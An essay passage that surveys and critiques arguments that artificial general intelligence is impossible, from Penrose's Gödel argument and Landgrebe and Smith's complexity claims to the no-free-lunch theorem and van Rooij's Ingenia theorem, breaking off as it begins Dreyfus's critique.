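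Penrose's own argument makes his position harder to hold. Turing imagined an "oracle", a device that would tell an ordinary computer whether any given program halts. A computer with an oracle can solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but we can construct a Gödel sentence for it too. Penrose accepts this, and infers that the missing theory must go beyond oracles, and beyond more powerful oracles that answer questions about the weaker ones. He doesn't know where this stops. If it never stops, his argument counts against any exact theory of the mind that we could understand and trust, including the new physics he hopes for.

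### What should computers fail to do?

The Gödel sentence of a particular machine is a less clear example of a task that the machine must fail than it seems. We can see that the sentence is true only if we know that the machine is consistent. We don't know this about a chatbot, and in fact we know that chatbots contradict themselves. If we can say only that the sentence is true provided that the machine is consistent, the machine can prove that too.

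No computer can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but people show no sign of being able to do this either. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is true if and only if a simple program that searches for an exception never halts. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture since 1742 and have not yet succeeded.

It can also be argued that no test could ever expose a computer, because everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program would produce exactly the same words. Penrose answers that a program with stored replies to every possible line of questioning would have to be impossibly large, and that whoever wrote the replies would need to understand the subject. This is fair, but it applies only to stored replies, and there are other ways to write such a program.

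Penrose expects sensitive enough questioning to expose a computer in most cases, because it lacks understanding. His example is a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some easy for people and hard for computers and others the reverse, which distinguished people from computers almost perfectly. But chess is finite, so a computer with enough time could solve any position by trying every continuation. The programs failed because they searched inefficiently, not because the answers were non-computable, and a better program might search more efficiently.

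His other prediction is about conversation. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary dialogue in which a robot mathematician discusses Gödel's theorem with its maker until the argument drives it mad. Penrose wrote in 1996 that he certainly did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Chatbots now discuss Gödel's theorem fluently, and AI systems have begun to produce research mathematics. Penrose could say that they do this without understanding, but he had expected the lack of understanding to be noticeable.

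## Is human intelligence too complex to model?

Penrose's argument depends on undiscovered physics. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach much the same conclusion without new physics. In their October 2026 essay, they call their position a version of strict materialism, so they don't think intelligence involves anything non-physical. They think that it comes from a system too complex for anyone ever to model adequately with mathematics, and that a computer can do nothing without a model.

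Their argument, which they set out at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human body and brain in their surroundings.
2. To give a machine human-level intelligence, engineers would have to emulate that system in software.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
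4. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. So no computer will have human-level intelligence.

According to this argument, the specific barrier to machine intelligence is that computers can only run models and lack adequate models of complex systems, so they will fail at open-ended conversation and in new situations.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call something a logic system if explicit equations capture its behavior. A pendulum clock is a logic system, and so is an airliner, even though it has millions of parts, because being complicated isn't the same as being complex. Complex systems include the weather, economies and living bodies. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith ascribe to them:

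- Their parts, and even the kinds of part, change over time.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways.
- All four of the basic physical forces act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to what any one of them will do.
- A supply of energy keeps them from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

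Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of such systems exist. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best possible computer model of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of what the weather does.

An earlier version of the argument was about conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that an AGI would have to talk with people about an open-ended variety of topics, and that no machine will ever do this. They gave three reasons. Conversations don't fit any known type of mathematical model, partly because a remark may depend on everything said before it, not just on the last remark. Conversations also vary so much that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. And people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a record of their words doesn't contain it.

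Variety alone can't be the obstacle. Go has more legal positions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program has seen more than a tiny fraction of them, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that programs have mastered the game. They could answer that the rules of Go never change, whereas people keep finding new things to do with words. Their argument therefore depends less on the number of possible conversations than on the claim that the process that produces them keeps changing. They state this claim in terms of ergodicity.

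### A bet that grows and shrinks

A process is ergodic if its average along one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll it once. In symbols, if *X*(*t*) is some quantity at time *t*, then

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*]

The left side is the average along a single history, and *E*[*X*] is the average over all histories. A process is non-ergodic if these averages differ or if the first does not converge.

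Suppose instead that you roll a die once and then write down that number forever. The average over all histories is still 3.5, but your own average will be a whole number from 1 to 6. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the two averages agree, from almost any starting point, if a system's overall statistics stay the same over time and it doesn't divide into separate regions that it can never leave. Your die example fails the second condition because it has six such regions, one for each number.

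Landgrebe and Smith borrow their main example from Ole Peters. In each round of a bet, a player's wealth grows by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and shrinks by 40% if it lands tails. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over many rounds, wins and losses roughly balance, so a single player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

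If everyone starts with $100, the two figures soon move far apart:

| Rounds | Average over all players | Player in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few players with very large winnings account for most of the average. An adviser who looked only at the average would recommend a bet that ruins nearly everyone who keeps making it.

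### From the bet to machine learning

Engineers train a model by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. If ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer *f*(*xᵢ*) is when the right answer is *yᵢ*, the average error over *n* examples is

*R̂* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Engineers use this number to estimate how wrong the model will be when people use it. The estimate is reliable only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, with each kind of case as common as before. For instance, a spam filter trained on emails that people have sorted may do badly once spammers start writing a different kind of email.

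Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it deals with are both non-ergodic, so the situations a machine encounters later will always differ from its training data. Making few errors in training is therefore "no guarantee as to future performance".

The bet supports this less well than it seems to, because it is non-ergodic but still easy to model. The coin has the same odds in every round, so a program that learned the two multipliers and their odds from early rounds would describe later rounds accurately, even after the players' wealth had moved far outside its earlier range. The two averages also agree if we average the logarithm of the multiplier rather than the multiplier itself. This gives ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053, which is the loss of about 5% a round that nearly every player suffers.

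Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example is simple and doesn't generalize to real complex systems. But if the example is simple, then a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. So they also need the claim that too little about brains and societies stays the same for a model to learn from.

### No guarantee

A machine with no guarantee of success may still succeed, and we can often put a limit on how much a change could hurt its performance. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and new kinds of case then replace 5% of the old ones. Even if it gets every new case wrong, its error rate can't exceed 7%. To show that a machine must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the world changes too much for it and that it can't keep learning as the world changes. Their formula implies only that some later situations will be new, which is also true of the situations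 people face.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He concludes that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. One of his examples is the self-driving car, which the book says needs "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers don't meet that standard. Rapaport would instead ask whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if they have some kinds that people don't.

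### Copying one person or making another

Rapaport mainly objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model of the brain. They write in their book that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and they complain that nobody can say which cells and molecules produce a particular memory. Rapaport replies that a machine can do what a person does without copying how the person does it. People also differ in intelligence, so a machine needs only to fall somewhere within the human range. He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

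The book's own definition of AGI supports him, because it only requires a machine to do about as well as people, who don't cope perfectly with the world's problems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the book, a machine would qualify if it could cope with those problems "with a degree of adequacy at least similar to that of human beings".

Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument is not about perfection. They say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on its first attempt. This correction is fair, but they must still explain why partial models, which they admit exist, can never become good enough. In the book, they argue that the results of an approximation will "deviate exponentially from reality".

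Small errors ruin long-range predictions of chaotic systems, but a machine can imitate a system without predicting it. Consider a sequence made by repeatedly replacing a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 25 steps the second is useless for predicting the first. Yet in the long run about a third of the numbers in each sequence are below ¼, so the second is still an excellent example of the same kind of behavior.

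Jonathan Simon makes the same distinction with hurricanes. Forecasters may not be able to say exactly where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, building an AGI requires only making another intelligent system, although someone who wants to live on as a computer copy of their own brain may need a model of that particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the rule for *x* never changes, whereas a brain keeps changing. But brains don't change so much that people stop being intelligent.

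Landgrebe and Smith also argue that intelligence needs the whole system, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of how the brain works impair intelligence. This is evidence of how much a brain depends on its parts, but not of what a different device would need. A bird that loses its feathers can't fly, but airplanes fly without them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers, "but we can fly".

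### People face the same world

Against the argument that a changing world defeats every model, Rapaport replies that people use incomplete models too, and that we could hardly act if we didn't ignore most of what is going on around us. Simon puts the problem as a dilemma. If coping with a hurricane requires an adequate model of it, then people can't cope with hurricanes either. If it requires less, a machine may also need less. The best tools people have for coping with hurricanes are computer models.

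Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain doesn't handle non-ergodic processes by running a mathematical model. They say it can respond adequately to them "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Their position is therefore consistent with the existence of intelligent people. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten objects that whatever is mathematically impossible for a computer must be impossible for a person too, but that doesn't follow if people do it without mathematics.

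But "without any preparation" is an exaggeration. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and each of us spends about two decades learning to be a competent adult. A person who handles a new situation well draws on both. If we count that as intelligence, we can't disqualify a machine just because it had to be trained.

A larger problem with the reply is that if a brain can deal with a complex system without an adequate model of it, perhaps a machine can too. Another commenter points out that an airplane wing deals well with turbulence that nobody could calculate in detail, because of its shape. Some devices that run programs can also deal with conditions they don't model. A digital thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 21. Its program contains no model of the weather, but it keeps the room warm through storms that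 no forecaster predicted, because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that every computer runs algorithms, but an algorithm can deal with something without being an adequate model of it. A thermostat, for example, can regulate a room's temperature without modelling how heat moves through the room. Conversation is far more complex, but that alone doesn't show that no algorithm can handle it.

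### Models that nobody wrote

Landgrebe and Smith's argument may seem to rest on the premise that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it. But as the Astral Codex Ten reviewer says, "we build stuff we don't understand all the time".

But Landgrebe and Smith have considered trained neural networks, the usual example of something we can build without understanding it. In their reply to a philosopher who believes that language models can understand, they call such networks "implicit" mathematics. A machine arrives at the equation by fitting data, instead of a mathematician working it out, and the result may have billions or trillions of parameters. They object that fitting data can capture only patterns that recur, and that no mathematics of either kind will capture a complex system as a whole. This objection doesn't require anybody to write the model down or understand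 it, so a skeptic can accept it without believing that we can build only what we understand. But it rests on the unproved claim that too little stays the same for a machine to learn from.

Simon suggests that neural networks may themselves be complex systems. A network's parameters keep changing during training, and it can get stuck in one of many states depending on the path it takes, so the process is non-ergodic. He adds that researchers can assemble living nerve cells into small programmable tissues, which would surely count as complex even if nothing in a computer does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that anything running on a computer remains a logic system, whose output can only resemble that of a complex system. They concede a lot about performance here, because a machine whose output resembled ours closely enough would perform as well as we do.

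The reviewer suggests that the argument may work better against attempts to make AI safe than against AI itself. If people can build systems too complex to predict, they may never be able to prove that those systems will behave as intended. This more modest conclusion fits the premises better, since they are mostly about what cannot be guaranteed.

### A brain whose equations we knew

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to Deutsch's principle, which implies that a quantum computer could simulate a brain.

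They first point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature, which mostly fit artificial or highly idealized situations. But AGI doesn't depend on the principle, since an approximate simulation of a brain should be enough.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody could obtain a brain's equations and starting state, or describe the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. This argument is about the limits of what people can find out. They "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known", whereas Penrose thinks that the brain's physics is not computable.

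Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and could not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain is simulated can't predict an open environment either. If the simulation received sights and sounds and could reply to them, it would respond to a new situation as that person would. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains respond adequately to new situations, and they call this ability intelligence, so by their own standard an exact simulation should be intelligent.

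### What kind of "cannot"?

Their conclusion remains surprisingly strong after that concession. The book says that a solution cannot exist "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and the publisher's description of the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) still calls AGI impossible for mathematical reasons. Yet the October essay refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which sounds like a claim about what people will manage to do.

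Rapaport distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems from the claim that no such method is possible. The book tends to conflate the two. Landgrebe and Smith argue for the first claim at length, surveying existing techniques and often adding a qualification such as "any known type of mathematical model", but their conclusion requires the second. They give Turing's result about halting as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof of their own.

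They do give reasons to doubt that a new method will appear. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists may be wrong about the future of mathematics.

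In the October essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics needed to model complex systems as a whole, even with the help of computers. They may be right, but this is an unproven opinion about human talent. They have also compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no similar law prevents people from modeling complex systems well enough to be useful, as weather forecasters do every day.

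Landgrebe and Smith do make a prediction that could count against them. They think the usual benchmarks are unreliable and expect better tests, with constantly renewed questions that developers keep out of the training data, to show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, since nearly every long message to a chatbot is a new sequence of tokens, and chatbots usually make sense of it. If Landgrebe and Smith mean that machines will fail in new *kinds* of situation, the prediction is more plausible, but they would have to say before the test how new a situation must be.

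## Do mathematics or the meaning of "general intelligence" rule it out?

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible but don't prove this as a theorem. Other skeptics have theorems, mostly about how much a system can learn from a limited set of examples. Others think no theorem is necessary, because phrases like "general intelligence" and "smarter than humans" are too vague to describe anything someone could build.

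### Smarter than a chimpanzee

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". His premise is correct. One person may be better with maps and another with people, and nobody can say which is more intelligent without deciding how much each ability counts. Russell, who quotes Kelly in his article on denial, agrees that it makes no sense to ask whether AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is more intelligent than Google's search engine.

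But as Russell points out, a machine that was better than people at every relevant ability would be smarter however those abilities were weighted, just as a crane is larger than us on all the usual measures. He then argues that Kelly's reasoning fails even without that assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for sequences of digits, and short-term memory is an important part of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, it is therefore also meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because we let them.

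AGI doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. A machine that could learn every intellectual task that people can learn would be an AGI even if it learned some quickly and others slowly, and nobody could say whether it was smarter than us overall. Kelly objects to ranking minds, so his argument counts at most against talk of superintelligence.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says human intelligence is itself specialized, so "artificial general intelligence" is a bad name for a machine that matches it. *The Relativity of AGI* likewise argues that people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and do badly at others, such as large-scale arithmetic, that are trivial for machines.

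We can support LeCun's claim by counting. A grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. A rule that sorts these pictures into two groups puts each picture in one or the other, so there are 2^(10³⁰) such rules. If a brain has 10²⁶ particles, as Landgrebe and Smith estimate, and a hundred yes-or-no facts are enough to describe each one, then the brain has at most 2^(10²⁸) possible states. It can't follow more rules than it has states, so people could learn at most a vanishingly small fraction of the rules for sorting even these tiny pictures.

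No machine of reasonable size could learn most of them either. But AGI only has to match people, so if people are specialized, a specialized machine can be an AGI. LeCun doesn't conclude that machines can't match us, and he has spent much of his career trying to build machines that learn more like people and animals.

### Dropping the word

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the term for political reasons. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender 2025), they call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and argue that people define it to suit their business or ideology. Mark Zuckerberg admits that he has no one-sentence definition, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office.

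Hanna and Bender think the vagueness is useful to the people selling AI. California's governor has suggested that AI can help solve traffic problems and homelessness, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt has said that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender think such promises give politicians an excuse to neglect housing and public services now and to leave AI companies unregulated.

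These are good reasons to be suspicious of the term "AGI", but they don't show that anything is impossible. If engineers built a machine that could do the work of lawyers, chemists and town planners, it would do that work equally well whether or not anyone called it "AGI". Hanna and Bender could still be right about the politics, since even a brilliant planning machine could not house anyone if the town refused to build houses.

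They also say that a chatbot is good at only one thing, predicting words from other words, but doing that well may require many other abilities, such as multiplication.

### No free lunch

The mathematical objection to general learning is more precise. Suppose you are learning which berries are poisonous. A berry is either red or not and either spotted or not, so there are four kinds. You already know whether three of them are poisonous, and now you see the fourth, a red berry with spots.

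| Red? | Spotted? | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Safe | Safe |
| No | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | Yes | Poisonous | Safe |

Each kind could be safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. Only two of them fit what you have seen. Rule A says that red berries are poisonous, and rule B says that red berries are poisonous unless they have spots. For a red berry with spots, the guess "poisonous" is right only under rule A, and "safe" is right only under rule B. So over all the rules that fit, either guess is right half the time.

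More examples don't help. With twenty yes-or-no features instead of two, there are 1,048,576 kinds of berry. A learner that has seen a million of them will still be right only half the time about the other 48,576, averaged over every rule that fits what it has seen. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. A learner that does better than chance under some rules must do worse than chance under others.

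*The Relativity of AGI* concludes that no machine can be a general learner, able to learn any task from data. That is correct if "any task" includes all possible rules equally, but the world isn't an even mix of all possible rules. If it were, you could do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a new kind of berry was poisonous, whatever you had seen before. Among the possible rules for twenty yes-or-no features, only 40 depend on a single feature, such as "red berries are poisonous" or "red berries are safe", while the total number of rules has more than 300,000 digits. In an even mix we would practically never meet one of those 40, but in real life we constantly meet simple rules, such as that fire burns whatever the day of the week and that a dog is still a dog when it moves across the garden.

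A learner can therefore beat chance in our world by preferring the kinds of rules that are common in it. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy (2024) notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that whether learning from experience works at all is a fact about our particular universe. Anyone who claims that machines can't learn what people learn therefore needs evidence about our universe, which the theorem doesn't provide.

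If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out AGI, it would also rule out intelligent people, since they have to guess about cases they haven't seen. The same reasoning would rule out evolution's success. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem that no method of searching for good solutions beats blind chance when results are averaged over every possible way of assigning success to the candidates. Evolution searches through possible organisms, and it does much better than blind chance because small genetic changes often make only small differences to how an animal fares.

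### General at what?

*The Relativity of AGI* also proves several theorems of its own. It defines AGI by a list of requirements, such as breadth and the ability to transfer what one has learned, and measures each on a chosen mixture of tasks with a fixed budget of time, memory and computing power. Whether a machine qualifies can then depend on the mixture. The proof is that a machine that does well at one task and badly at another will pass a test made up entirely of the first task and fail a test made up entirely of the second.

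Another theorem is that a small change in the mixture of tasks can stop a machine from counting as an AGI. The change replaces some of the tasks with one that the machine fails. The paper concludes that an arbitrarily small change is enough, but this doesn't follow from the proof, which replaces a larger share of the tasks than the definition allows an AGI to fail. Suppose an AGI may fail at 10% of tasks, and a machine fails at 3%. If we replace 5% of the tasks with ones it can't do, it will fail at just under 8% and still qualify.

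The paper also argues that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program is an AGI, and that an AGI couldn't settle the question about itself either. The argument is similar to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Even if no test can identify every AGI, one could still exist, just as good doctors exist although medical schools have no infallible procedure for recognizing them.

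The paper concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify the tasks are "not false but undefined". Like Prospect's charge that the idea is meaningless, this objection applies equally to the claim that AGI is impossible, until someone says which tasks a machine will never learn. The usual definition partly specifies the tasks by limiting them to intellectual ones that people can do, but it leaves open which people, how much time they get and how many mistakes they may make. We could settle these questions by choosing, say, every desk job that someone does for pay today, and requiring the machine to make no more mistakes than a competent employee. The resulting definition would be relative to a set of tasks, but it would still be a good target for an engineer.

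Human intelligence is relative in the same way. Nearly everyone would fail a test that required multiplying hundred-digit numbers in their head. Evolution still produced people who can learn law and chemistry.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The most ambitious mathematical argument against AGI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition, which they call AGI, is intractable. They think AGI is possible in principle because they accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation. But they add the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

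A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ instead, solving the problem soon becomes impractical. At *n* = 100, a computer that takes a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for *n*³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. Van Rooij and colleagues show that their problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems that people have tried and failed to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

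The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI by learning from examples of human behavior. She gets every advantage. Her data contain no errors, she can have as many examples as she has time to collect, and she may use any method of machine learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The examples come from a distribution *D*, which fixes how likely each pair is. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

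Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *Bₛ* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of a situation's description. The fraction |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| is therefore the chance that a random behavior is human-like. The program has to beat this chance by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program may also be very small, within the same kind of limit.

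Suppose there are 100 possible behaviors, and a person might show any of 20 of them. A program that chooses at random will be human-like 20% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, Dr. Ingenia's program passes if it is human-like 20.1% of the time, and she may need a thousand attempts to find it. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this low standard deliberately. They reason that if meeting even this standard is intractable, building a really human-like machine must be at least as hard.

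### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues prove their result by connecting Dr. Ingenia's problem to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* zeros and ones and *y* is a single zero or one. You are promised that either some efficient program of at most a certain length *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*, or no program of that length does appreciably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

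The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give her method the samples as if each *x* were a situation and each *y* were what a person did in it.
3. Run the method many times, test each program it produces on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, her method can't have found one.
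5. So the score of the best program shows which case is true, and we have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. Hirahara proved that there is no such way, so Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that learning human-like behavior from data would take an astronomical amount of time and data in all but trivially simple situations. They therefore expect any AI built in the next few decades to be a "decoy", which looks human-like but goes wrong in an enormous number of cases. They argue that splitting the job into parts doesn't help, because quickly learning the parts and putting them together would be a fast way to learn the whole.

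Van Rooij and colleagues even say that present systems fail to meet the low standard in the theorem. This is very hard to believe. If you ask a chatbot for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", which a program typing five letters at random would do about once in 12 million attempts. They reply that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests. They are right that careful tests have revealed many mistakes that people wouldn't make, but a system can make many such mistakes and still do far better than chance. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which would let them dismiss any test that a machine passed.

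### Whose behavior?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks he has found the mistake in the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. The second step of the argument depends on this change, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance may be unrelated to human behavior. A method that learns human behavior might fail on them, and then we couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

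So the proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind. As Guerzhoy says, computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. The proof doesn't show that human behavior is a distribution that no fast method can learn.

Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on people, so we could replace "human behavior" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to train image classifiers. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which requires only averaging the brightness of the pixels.

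A problem can be intractable in general while many cases of it are easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, in which you choose "true" or "false" for each of many statements to meet a list of conditions. Nobody has a fast method for every such list, but there is one for lists in which no condition mentions more than two statements. Learning human behavior might be one of the easier cases, because human behavior has a lot of structure. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, for example, and people writing English rarely type random letters. Guerzhoy hasn't proved that this structure makes human behavior easy to learn, and he doesn't claim to.

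Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij said the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But Guerzhoy objects to what the theorem assumes about the data. The closest thing to a reply is a point he attributes to van Rooij and the paper, that *D* isn't completely arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this requirement excludes far too little. It allows distributions in which people mostly produce gibberish, and others in which they respond to every situation with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles messages so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly unscramble them.

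A defender could try to repair the proof by finding human behavior that is as hard to learn as a hash function. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so someone could work out a hash by hand. But if the data include this person's written steps, the machine may be able to learn the procedure from them. Without those steps, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting someone's coded messages without the secret key. People couldn't learn it from examples either, so an AGI wouldn't need to.

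An earlier paper that van Rooij wrote with Baggio, *Theory Before the Test* (2021), supports Guerzhoy's side of the dispute. They say that when a psychologist's model of some mental ability turns out to be intractable, this shows that the theory has too few constraints, not necessarily that it is wholly misconceived. For instance, an intractable model of how an animal chooses among feeding sites becomes tractable if we assume that the animal considers no more than five sites. By the same standard, the Ingenia Theorem could simply be a sign that the model of learning from human behavior needs more realistic assumptions about that behavior.

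Even a repaired proof would cover only one way of building AGI, which is to learn from samples of what people do, as Dr. Ingenia has to. Copying a brain would use different data, and so would building a machine that learns by experiment which actions succeed. An AGI also doesn't have to be human-like. A machine that did every task correctly would sometimes differ from people because people make mistakes.

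### Could evolution have done it?

Van Rooij and colleagues say that we can think of building a human-like AI as searching for it in a space of possibilities. Evolution also carried out such a search, which produced us. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, examines whether evolution's search was tractable. It begins with the problem of how a brain can choose good actions in time for them to be useful. Always finding the best action is intractable, so psychologists have suggested that evolution gave us methods that need less computation. In some theories the mind weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, in others it has a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and in others it consists entirely of specialized parts.

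Rich and colleagues prove that finding a design of any of these kinds is an intractable problem, so psychologists who say evolution found the design have only moved the difficulty from the mind to evolution. This is a fair criticism of the theories. But people exist, so evolution must have got around the difficulty somehow. Perhaps the problems it faced were easier than the worst cases, or perhaps none of the theories describes what it produced. Either way, the intractability of the general problem didn't prevent evolution from making a mind, so a similar proof doesn't show that engineers can't make one.

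Children are an even closer comparison to Dr. Ingenia, since they learn how people behave largely by watching and listening. If nobody could feasibly learn human behavior from examples, children couldn't either. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children don't start from nothing, because they are born with human brains. That is true, so a learner with a suitable starting point can learn human behavior in about twenty years. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find such a starting point for a machine, but as far as he knows, nobody has proved that they can't.

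## Does intelligence need a living body?

Children learn human behavior in about twenty years, using their bodies as well as their brains. They can knock things over and see what happens, and they get hungry, tired and hurt. Many skeptics think this is why children become intelligent and computers can't, but they disagree about why the body matters. Some say that skill comes from having a body, and others that much of what people know intuitively can't be put into a computer. Still others say that only living things have goals, or that only something like a brain can understand.

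### Chairs and tired legs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus put the body at the center of his case against AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked four assumptions behind the AI research of his day, when most researchers wrote explicit rules for their programs:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works with on-off signals, as a digital computer does.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information.
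- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture everything people know how to do, even if people don't follow those rules themselves.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense without the others.

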